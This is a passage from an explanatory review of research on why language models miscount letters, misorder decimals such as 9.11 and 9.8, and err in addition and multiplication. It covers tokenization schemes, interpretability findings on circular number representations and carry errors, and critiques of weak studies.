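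*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. One task is to count all the characters in a string, which is related to counting a particular letter but not the same. With four examples in the prompt and no chain of thought, accuracy rose from 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 95.8% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Larger models can therefore do well on this task without writing the letters out.

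How much a chain of thought adds is less clear. With no examples in the prompt, the models gave the correct length for these shares of English words:

| English words | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 97.7% | 100% |
| Six or more tokens | 46.2% | 75% |

The 29-point difference for the longest words cannot all be attributed to the chain of thought, because the two columns combine results from different sets of models. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, ran only without a chain of thought. Gemma4 31B ran both ways and scored about the same on the tasks it already did well. On a palindrome-recognition test, a chain of thought raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% with no examples but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% with four examples. Larni and colleagues tested no frontier models, so these results do not establish how much a chain of thought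 helps the leading chatbots.

Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words, which helps separate tokenization from other causes. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so the drop in the table might reflect length alone. Tokenizers split the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, the random strings should be harder. Across all tasks, 25 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

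### Why grouping digits from the left causes errors

Numbers have a similar problem. In GPT-3, BPE determined which numbers got their own token, so "710" might be one token and "711" two. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI gave every number of up to three digits its own token and split longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. People instead group digits from the right, as in "8,302,080", so that each group has the same place value in every number.

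Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, illustrate the difference with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | "8", "302", "080" | "3", "529", "456" | "11", "831", "536" |
| From the left | "830", "208", "0" | "352", "945", "6" | "118", "315", "36" |

With grouping from the right, the model can add matching tokens:

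080 + 456 = 536

302 + 529 = 831

8 + 3 = 11

These three results are the answer's tokens in reverse order. Other sums may also need a carry from one group to the next.

With grouping from the left, adding matching tokens gives:

830 + 352 = 1182

208 + 945 = 1153

0 + 6 = 6

The leading 1 of 1153 carries over and turns 1182 into 1183. The digits are now correct, but they are grouped as 1183, 153 and 6, while the answer's tokens are "118", "315" and "36". The fourth digit, 3, has to move from the first group to the second. No token in the answer is the sum of two tokens in the question.

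Singh and Strouse could not change OpenAI's tokenizer, so they added commas to the numbers, which forced it to group digits from the right. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight worked examples. With the commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

Familiarity is unlikely to explain why commas helped, because other separators, such as "#" and "$", worked about as well. The extra steps of computation that additional tokens give the model are also an unlikely explanation, because separators placed from the left added the same number of tokens but did not produce the gain.

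In a larger set of 1,300 problems, with ordinary grouping from the left, GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of the problems in which the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% of those in which it was longer than both. When it failed on the longer answers, it nearly always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the one that has to move between groups in the example above. A missed carry would make that digit wrong by one, but the errors varied widely in size, so missed carries cannot explain all of them.

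Misalignment between the two numbers mattered much less. In two thirds of the problems in the easier set, the numbers had different lengths, so their digit groups did not line up when counted from the left, but the model still solved most of these problems.

GPT-3.5 could also correct the grouping when the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering. It then did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. The effect of grouping was weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 version but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. All of these experiments changed the text the model received and measured its answers. Singh and Strouse left the internal mechanism to interpretability researchers, whose work on how models compute sums appears under "Addition and multiplication".

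### Changing how models split text

Developers have split numbers into tokens in four ways. Singh and Strouse list the schemes that older models use. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) covers Gemma and Qwen, *IGC* (2025) covers Llama 3.1, and *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-4o.

| How the tokenizer splits numbers | Models |
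|---|---|
| Whatever pieces BPE produced | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen |
| Threes from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 |
| Threes from the right | Arcee's Trinity models |

Single-digit tokens avoid the alignment problem because no token contains more than one column. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models with single-digit tokens consistently did arithmetic better than models with other tokenization schemes. The drawback is that a nine-digit number takes nine tokens instead of three. PaLM and the first Llama models used single digits before Singh and Strouse published their results. Researchers had already been putting spaces or commas between digits to get around irregular tokens, so the idea appears to come from ordinary testing.

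Recent Claude models split numbers into groups of three digits, but the direction of grouping is uncertain. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) counted the tokens in increasingly long numbers on two Claude models in September 2026. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on. The paper interprets this as grouping from the left, but grouping from the right would give the same counts.

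Grouping digits from the right has the clearest link to a published diagnosis. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) cite Singh and Strouse as the reason that the tokenizer of Arcee's openly released Trinity models splits 1234567 into "1", "234" and "567". Their first version took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits, so they replaced it with a faster one that gives the same splits for numbers of up to 510 digits. Grouping from the right is an engineering fix that followed from tests of a model's answers. In their account of the tokenizer, they do not report how much it improved Trinity's arithmetic.

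StochasTok keeps the tokenizer but randomly splits some tokens during training. After tokenizing a text, the program picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same string. By default, it makes one attempt for every ten tokens. The model might therefore see "example" as one token in one place and as "exam" and "ple" in another, which gives it evidence about the word's spelling.

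Sims and colleagues first tested StochasTok on a model with 50 million parameters. After fine-tuning on word games, such as picking which of four words has the most n's, the model reached near-perfect accuracy. A model trained with ordinary tokenization could not reach high accuracy with the same fine-tuning. StochasTok did not reduce performance on standard language benchmarks. Models trained on addition with StochasTok also reached near-perfect accuracy, even when the numbers in the test questions were split in ways that did not appear in training.

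Developers can also apply the method to an existing model. After 30,000 training steps with ordinary tokenization, the 50-million-parameter model needed only 2,000 more with StochasTok to reach near-perfect scores on the word games. A similar retrofit worked on GPT-2. Sims and colleagues later found that the models' activations for different splits of the same word become more alike from layer to layer, which helps explain the improvement but did not lead to the method. They leave tests on larger, more capable models to future work.

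Models that read bytes, such as Google's ByT5 (2021), avoid learned tokens altogether. ByT5's appeal is that it handles typos and unusual words well, which ordinary tests can measure without any internal analysis. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer was substantially more robust to typos and other changes in spelling or formatting than models with standard tokenizers.

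The main drawback of byte-level models is again that their sequences are longer. In the TokSuite experiment, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model, compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Newer designs reduce this problem by combining bytes into larger patches inside the model, but Sims and colleagues judge that models with ordinary tokens remain more efficient and practical. Reading bytes also gives a model access to individual letters, but it may still miscount them, since models miscount repeated tokens too.

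## Why a model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In 2024 many chatbots said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 or 9.9. The question became popular that July, after a singer on a Chinese talent show beat a rival by 13.8% of the vote to 13.11%. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans* reports that most models, and a surprising number of people, picked 13.11% as the larger share. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, counted wrong answers from eight of 12 popular models, including GPT-4o.

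Researchers have blamed the tokenizer, the way models represent digits, misleading associations with dates and Bible verses, and the format of the prompt.

### Tokens, digits and magnitudes

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the last tokens and picks 11. Ni offers no experiment to support this, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct is a counterexample. It tokenizes each digit separately, so it never receives "11" as one token, yet *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows it making the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.8. Its chain of thought includes the faulty step "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8".

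Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store a number as separate digits. They asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. Its error rate was 8% when the hundreds digit differed, 3% for tens and 6% for units, whereas a model that compared values should find a difference in the hundreds much easier to judge than one in the units. Probes that place each separate digit on a circle (see "Addition and multiplication") recovered all of a number's digits about 91% of the time, while a probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time.

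Levy and Geva also edited Llama's activations at layer 3 to change one digit by five. The output changed exactly as intended in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The digit representation therefore affects the answer, but the model may also use other representations of the number.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) cites Levy and Geva's work as a likely explanation of the 9.11 error, but Levy and Geva did not test decimals. Also, a model that compared the digits in order would get the question right, because after the matching 9s it would compare 8 with 1. To get it wrong, the model has to treat the digits after the point as the whole number 11.

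There is also evidence that models compare magnitudes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct picks the larger of two whole numbers. The model encodes the size of each number along a direction in its activations. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, and MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two. Patching the two sizes changed which number the model picked, and freezing 12 of those neurons made the patching much less effective. The same mechanism could produce the 9.11 error if it received 11 and 8 instead of the full decimals, but this is a guess because the experiments used only whole numbers of equal length.

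A model might also represent the correct ranking of two numbers internally and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. It answered correctly 55% of the time, while a probe could read the correct ranking from its activations 95% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to 96.4%, and training the probe along with the model raised it to 95.8%. Across seven models, however, training with the probe averaged 94.8%, compared with 91.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's may have little to do with the 9.11 error, because the models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

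### Bible verses and dates

In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released Monitor, a tool for inspecting and steering the neurons (single units in the MLP layers) of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Transluce had trained a second model to write a description of every neuron (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Monitor uses these descriptions to group the neurons that are active on a prompt, and users can then strengthen or weaken a whole group.

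In one demonstration, Transluce applied Monitor to the question about 9.8 and 9.11 and found groups of neurons linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Both associations favour the wrong answer, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. According to Sandoval, turning these neurons down reduced the error rate by 21%.

The drop suggests that the neurons contribute to the error, but it does not establish that the model reads 9.11 as a verse, because neurons described as responding to Bible verses may also respond to other text. Some evidence from chatbots' answers fits the idea that models misread the question. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi corrected themselves once users added "in terms of numerical value". But the extra words might have helped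 for another reason, since Kimi also corrected itself when a user asked it to reason step by step, according to the South China Morning Post's *Maths test stumps AI models*.

A correct answer after neurons are suppressed may not mean that the model's underlying ability has improved. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a user reports that Llama answered zero when asked how many r's are in "berry". Monitor showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is short for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama correctly answered two. But two is also a likely guess for a short word, so this single prompt cannot show whether the model had become better at counting.

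### The effect of the prompt format

Sandoval asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in several formats. The model answered correctly when the question was followed by "Answer:", which Sandoval calls the simple format. It answered incorrectly when the question came between "Q:" and "A:". For the model's official chat format, the paper gives error rates of both 95% and 100%. The two numbers have the same tokens in every format, so tokenization alone cannot explain the error.

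Sandoval used the logit lens to find where the two runs diverge. At layer 25 of 32, the token "9" became the top prediction in the simple format but had a probability of only 0.3% in the question-and-answer format, where "both" led with 36.5%. Sandoval interprets this as the point where the model commits to the right answer. But "9.8" and "9.11" both begin with "9", so a high probability for that token shows only that the model is about to name a number, not which one.

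Sandoval then tried activation patching. Copying all of a layer's activations from the simple format into the question-and-answer format produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads at layer 10 corrected the answer, but doing so at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the opposite direction, from the failing format into the working one, caused the error. For this question, the attention output at layer 10 appears to be enough to change the answer.

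The procedure makes it hard to say why. Sandoval patched the prompts position by position, but "Q:" puts the numbers at later positions than in the simple format, so many of the transplanted vectors came from a different word. This mismatch could explain the gibberish, which Sandoval attributes to incompatible representations. It also means the successful patch did not simply replace each number's activations with better ones.

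### One thousand runs of one prompt

The paper reports that the transplant worked in 1,000 of 1,000 runs and gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7 to 100%. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable next token. Repeating the same prompt with the same patch should therefore give the same answer every time. This means the 1,000 runs amount to one observation, and the interval describes how reliably the computer repeats a calculation.

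Different pairs of numbers would provide independent evidence, and Sandoval tested five:

| Pair | Simple format | Question-and-answer format | After the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | No repair needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | No repair needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | No repair needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong |

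The transplant corrected the model's answer on one of the two pairs it had originally gotten wrong. Sandoval reports success on four of five, apparently by counting the three pairs the model already answered correctly. If the two failures were a random sample of such errors, one success would be compatible with a true repair rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

Even the one success has another possible explanation. The correct answer, 9.8, is also the first number in the question, so a patch that only made Llama more likely to choose the first number could produce the same result. Yuchi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had a similar preference for position, almost always choosing the second number, whatever its value. Asking "Which is bigger: 9.11 or 9.8?" would help to separate the two explanations.

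The transplant also has no obvious practical use, because it needs activations from a run in the simple format, and that run already gives the right answer. A developer could just change the prompt. The transplant worked on only one of two failing pairs, so it does not yet count as a research repair either.

### Even and odd heads

The paper's most surprising claim is that only the even-numbered heads at layer 10 can compare numbers. Sandoval reports that transplanting any eight of the 16 even heads always corrects the error, that transplanting seven or fewer never does, and that no combination of odd heads works. No published replication or detailed criticism of this result appears to exist, but the paper itself contains good reasons to doubt it.

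The paper's results conflict. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads. In one figure, each even-numbered head succeeds 100% of the time on its own, but in a table, single heads succeed 0% of the time. An appendix also lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one that works.

The amount of testing is implausible too. Sandoval describes trying every combination of one to 16 heads in each group, 50 times each:

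2 × (2¹⁶ − 1) × 50 ≈ 6.6 million runs

The paper reports a total of more than 3,000 trials and a computing time of four to five hours. Completing 6.6 million runs in five hours would require over 360 runs a second, with prompts processed one at a time.

The proposed mechanism does not work either. Sandoval writes that a correct comparison needs five SAE features, that each even head contributes to two or three of them, and that eight heads are needed to activate all five. But five heads, one for each feature, would be enough, so some sets of seven should succeed. The paper reports that none do. There is also no reason to expect even and odd heads to differ, because their numbering does not affect the sum of their outputs.

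NYU Tandon's publicity piece, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, overstated the result further by reporting a 60% improvement in accuracy with no effect on overall performance. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that must be replaced for the transplant to work, and the experiments did not measure overall performance.

### Are the explanations compatible?

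Several of these explanations could be true together. A model might be able to read "9.11" as a decimal, a date or a verse, and the format of the prompt might affect which reading it uses. Under the wrong reading, it would compare 11 with 8 as whole numbers, using either their digits or their magnitudes. Tokenization could make this more likely by treating "11" as a single token.

The evidence for this combined account is thin. In Sandoval's test, most of the listed neurons that respond to "9.11" were only slightly more active in the chat format than in the simple one. Steering eight neurons chosen because they were more active in the chat format never corrected the answer. Sandoval chose the neurons differently from Transluce, so this does not replicate Transluce's test, but the result doesn't support the idea that the format affects the answer through these neurons. A better test would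 turn down Transluce's date and verse neurons in both formats, on many pairs of numbers, and check whether the difference between the formats disappears.

Llama correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in the question-and-answer format, although this pair has the same form as 9.8 and 9.11. If Llama were generally unable to compare decimals of different lengths, it should have trouble with both pairs. The two pairs it got wrong, out of five, both include a number ending in ".11". Something about that ending might matter, but two failures are too few to tell.

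### What changed in released models

There is no public record of a developer changing a released model because of any of these explanations. The documented remedies are more general. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* trains a model to use a code interpreter and a search engine, so it doesn't have to compare the numbers internally. Ni concludes that, for models that have already been trained, the remedies that work most consistently are fine-tuning on varied numerical examples and adding support during use, such as tools or step-by-step reasoning.

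In Ni's tests on a broad set of number tasks, a high reasoning setting raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers longer than the benchmark's standard range, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on numbers within that range. The high setting also used about 21 times as many tokens per request.

A related error appeared in the chat version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a user reports that this version solved 5.9 = x + 5.11 in only 4 of 50 attempts, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning solved it in 47. The format mattered here too, since putting the prompt on one line instead of three raised the chat version's success rate from about 10% to about 45%.

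## Addition and multiplication

Addition is one of the calculations that researchers have traced most closely inside language models. By 2023 the best models rarely made a mistake when adding two numbers, but they could not multiply long ones. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, put 100 questions of each kind to GPT-4, a model from that year, and report these accuracies:

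| Digits in each number | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 43% | 29% |
| 4 | 99% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 0% |

Long multiplication consists of single-digit products and additions. GPT-4 could do both, which suggests that the difficulty lay in combining them.

### Numbers on circles

Llama 3 models receive any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so they cannot add digit by digit as people do on paper. They must represent each number as a vector that later layers can calculate with.

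Several research groups have found that models place each number on a set of circles, one for each of several moduli. A number's position on a circle depends only on its remainder after division by the modulus. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from a company that specialises in interpretability, gives the example of 17. Dividing 17 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the number sits at position 1 on the mod-2 circle. By the same rule, its position is 2 on the circle for 5 and 7 on the circle for 10. On the mod-100 circle, its position is simply 17. On the circle for modulus T, the number n has the coordinates:

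x = cos(2πn ÷ T)

y = sin(2πn ÷ T)

Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, after the mathematical technique of building a pattern out of waves. To add two numbers on a circle, a model only has to add their angles, as when someone works out what a clock will show in five hours. For 6 + 8, the circles give:

mod 2: 0 + 0 = 0

mod 5: 1 + 3 = 4

mod 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4

mod 100: 6 + 8 = 14

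The mod-100 circle could identify any number below 100 on its own, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the mod-2 circle, 14 is directly opposite both. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model relies on this separation by switching off the two neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that track whether a sum is odd or even. The model then assigned less probability to the right answer and more to its neighbours.

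### From two numbers to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark then fitted the models' activations for each number to a shape that combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. They call this shape a generalised helix, because stretching a circle along a line makes a helix.

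To test whether models use the helix, researchers gave a model a sum and replaced the activation for its first number with an artificial one, calculated from the helix for a different number. If the model uses the helix, its output should move towards the answer for the new number. At the best layer, the artificial activation raised the new answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for a real activation copied from another run. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work.

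In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they describe the calculation in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle stage relies on a standard identity:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

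The researchers could not find this multiplication of cosines and sines in the model, so this central step is still a conjecture. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

Feucht and colleagues came closer to the central step. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write the sum onto the circles. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the same MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points at the sum's position on that circle.

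The experiment left all the other layers intact, so it does not show that Llama adds with 28 neurons alone. Feucht and colleagues probably also missed some neurons for the larger circles, since most of the errors in the second test came from sums of two large numbers. When they steered Llama towards a different sum, they had to push the activations to about ten times their usual distance from the centre of each circle, so the circles clearly influence the answer but may not determine it at their natural size.

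### A method or a bag of rules?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of neurons differently, as a "bag of heuristics". The study covered all four basic operations and selected the 200 most influential neurons in each of the last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. For each operation, about 91% of these neurons matched a simple rule. When the model solves 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer.

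They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that follow one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applies, and by less on problems where it doesn't.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an account of addition in Claude that lies somewhere between the two. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, summarise it as two parallel paths, one for the coarse size of the result and one for its fine detail. For 36 + 59, a rough estimate of about 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to identify 95.

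Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 4 fits one of Nikankin's rules, and it also marks a position on the mod-10 circle. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 gives the same kind of information as a large circle or Anthropic's coarse path.

The accounts differ on whether the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of unrelated rules, while Feucht and colleagues found groups of neurons whose outputs make sense only when added together. For sums of small numbers, the group description seems better supported, because it predicts what each neuron contributes and the predictions hold across sums, months, weekdays and hours. The group description may not extend to other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, for dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of what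 a model uses than a general-purpose compression of the activations did. In Nikankin's experiments, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

If a model adds by one method, an engineer might be able to correct a faulty step, but a model that uses thousands of separate rules has no single step to correct. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that improving arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture instead of steering.

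### Correct sums and wrong answers

Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the cause of errors by comparing 50 problems that Llama solved with 50 that it did not. On average, the failed problems matched more rules than the solved ones, though the researchers had expected them to match fewer. But in the failed problems, the matching neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. This is close to restating the error, since a model answers wrongly when the right answer's score is too low.

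Feucht and colleagues located one failure more precisely. They asked Llama questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. When they copied part of the activation from this question into an ordinary sum, Llama answered 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because questions about months never need a hundreds digit.

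Llama often fails when the number of months is large, as in "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. On the months questions that Llama got wrong, the copied activations still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of these errors therefore arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum back into a month. The study does not explain how that conversion works or try to fix it.

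A model's accuracy on the same calculation can depend on how the question is written. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same 2,520 multiplications in three forms. It solved 75.4% of them as symbols, 65.3% as word problems and 96.9% as Python code. The most influential neurons overlapped across the three forms. Copying these neurons' activations from a successful run in code or words into a failed run in symbols corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

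They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared mechanism, not from a different mechanism. But they copied activations at the last token from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could read the answer at that position from layer 19, so they may have copied over a finished answer. The transplant also needs a run that already succeeded, as Sandoval's does for 9.11, so in practice a user would do better to ask the question as code.

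### Carry errors

Carrying becomes harder when a problem has several long numbers. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to compute the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. Most of its errors were off by one, as they would be if the model carried one too many or one too few.

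Wen and colleagues explain these errors with a quantity they call the carry potential. They first add the digits in each column without any carrying, which gives the column's raw sum. The carry potential of a column is then:

carry potential = (raw sum one column to the right ÷ 10) + (raw sum two columns to the right ÷ 100) + …

Rounded down, it equals the true carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the raw sums are 5 for the hundreds, 14 for the tens and 11 for the units. For the hundreds column:

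carry potential = 14 ÷ 10 + 11 ÷ 100 = 1.51

This gives a carry of 1, and 5 + 1 = 6 is the first digit of the answer, 651.

They propose that Qwen estimates the carry potential with some random noise and then rounds the result down. Errors are therefore more likely when the potential is close to a whole number. At 1.51, the noise would have to reach almost half a unit to change the carry. They estimate from Qwen's errors that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Their formula then predicts a wrong carry about 2% of the time at a potential of 1.10 and about 34% at 0.98.

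Qwen's errors broadly followed this pattern, peaking near whole numbers and becoming rarest halfway between. The fitted curve accounted for 80% of the variation. Noise could cause this pattern, but so could limited lookahead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only a short way ahead when they carry. Such a model would also make most of its errors when the potential is close to a whole number, because the carry then often depends on columns further to the right.

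Wen and colleagues also steered Qwen's last layer from the average activation for one carry towards the average for the next, and the output digit changed. Activations near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is weaker evidence about carrying than it sounds, because the two averages also belonged to different output digits. Pushing from the average for "4" to the average for "5" would probably produce a 5 even if the direction did not represent carrying.

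Their correction method gives better evidence that the carry is the weak point. One probe reads the last digit of the raw sum and another reads the carry potential. If the digit Qwen is about to write doesn't fit these readings, a program replaces it. The method raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%. In a separate test with a stricter setting, it reached 86.7%. Replacing the first probe's reading with the true raw sum raised that to 90.5%, while replacing the second probe's reading with the true carry raised it to 96.0%.

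The method repairs errors only slightly better than a simpler one. A single probe trained to read the correct digit, without modeling carries, reached 89.13%.

### Probes that flag wrong steps

Researchers can also use probes to prompt a model to try again. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Google's Gemma 2 2B while it added three-digit numbers. Probes on the later layers could predict both the first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the correct answer, each with over 90% accuracy. Probes that predicted whether the two would match were also over 90% accurate, on a test set in which half the answers were wrong.

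A probe might reach such accuracy by computing the sum itself. Sun and colleagues argue against this because other probes could decode almost all the digits of the two input numbers at layer 5, but the correct answer could only be decoded much later. They suggest that the probes refine partial information about the answer that the model has computed but fails to fully use.

They then applied a probe to word problems that Gemma solved in written steps, each with an explicit equation. The probe was trained only on plain sums, but it still classified about 85% of the steps correctly. Across 685 steps, it flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. After each flagged step, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo it. With the best messages, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

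Detecting an error is evidently much easier than getting the model to correct it. The same kind of retry corrected only 0.08% of the wrong digits when Wen and colleagues tried it on Qwen. Gemma wrote each step as an equation, so an ordinary calculator could have found and corrected every wrong sum more simply, without reading any activations.

### Why long multiplication fails

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with one that did not. Both had two layers with four attention heads each and were trained from scratch on the same 80,800 problems. They differed only in how the training examples presented the work.

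Bai and colleagues trained one model on only problems and answers, which they call standard fine-tuning, and it solved fewer than 1% of the test problems. They trained the other with implicit chain of thought, a method in which the examples at first include written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the total, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The model had to do more of the calculation internally with each deletion, and it ended with 100% accuracy.

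To find out what this model had learned, Bai and colleagues set out what each digit of a product depends on. A partial product is one digit of the first number times one digit of the second, and it belongs to a particular column of the answer. Counting columns from 0 at the units, the product of digit i and digit j belongs to column i + j. For each column:

running sum = all partial products in the column + carry from the column to its right

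digit of the answer = last digit of the running sum

carry to the next column = running sum ÷ 10, rounded down

For 12 × 34, this gives:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom row up gives 408. With two four-digit numbers, the dependencies are much longer. The fourth digit from the right has four partial products of its own, and its carry depends on six more. But the running sum condenses all the information needed from the columns to the right into one number.

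Only the successful model had learned these dependencies. When the researchers changed a single input digit, the successful model's scores changed for the output digits that depend on it. In the failed model, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to changes in the earlier input digits. A probe also read the running sum far more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one.

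Attention patterns show that each first-layer head in the successful model attends to one digit from each number. The model stores information about the product of those two digits at the current token's position. When the model writes a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold information about the relevant products. For the third digit from the right, these are the three partial products in its column and the ones that determine its carry.

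The models write their answers starting with the units digit. During training, the failed model quickly learned the first two digits and the last, and later the third, but it never learned the four between the third and the last. About 81% of its individual digits were correct, yet almost every complete answer contained an error. A larger version with 12 layers and eight heads per layer stalled in the same way.

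### Training a model to track the running sum

Bai and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a repair that needs no written steps. They attached a small linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum at each digit. Its error counts towards the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × squared error in the running sum

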